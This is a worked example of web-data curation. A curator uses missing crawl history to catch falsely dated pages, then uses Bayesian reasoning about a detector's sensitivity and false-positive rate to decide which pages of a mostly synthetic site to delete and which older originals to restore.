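Sixty of the new pages are dated 2019, but no crawl before 2024 contains them. Common Crawl misses many pages, so one missing page would be weak evidence of a false date. But if it usually captured half of the site's pages, it would be very unlikely to miss all 60 unless something had kept crawlers out of that section. The curator therefore treats these dates as false and keeps the 60 pages in the new group. Relying on the printed dates would have exempted them as human writing.

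About a quarter of sites that first appeared in early 2025 were mostly synthetic, so 25% is a fair starting probability for a site from that period. At a sensitivity of 98% and a false-positive rate of 0.12%, a positive result raises that probability to 99.6%. Even if the false-positive rate on recent sites were 2%, the probability would be 94%.

A "mostly synthetic" set may still include some human pages. Running Pangram 4 on all 250 pages costs about $75 at 600 words a page, and it flags 231 of them. Its sensitivity is 87%, so it would flag about 218 on average even if every page were synthetic. The 19 unflagged pages are therefore probably synthetic pages that it missed.

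The curator deletes all 250 new pages and keeps the 150 old ones. For 40 of the old articles, deduplication had kept a reworded copy from 2025, so the curator restores the earliest version from the archive. The curator also logs the date boundary, the scores and the version of each detector, in case a better detector later produces different results.

If Pangram 4 had flagged only 120 of the new pages, the right action would instead have been to delete only those 120. The correction would then put the number of synthetic pages at about 138, so about 18 of the 130 unflagged pages would be synthetic and about 86% would be human-written.
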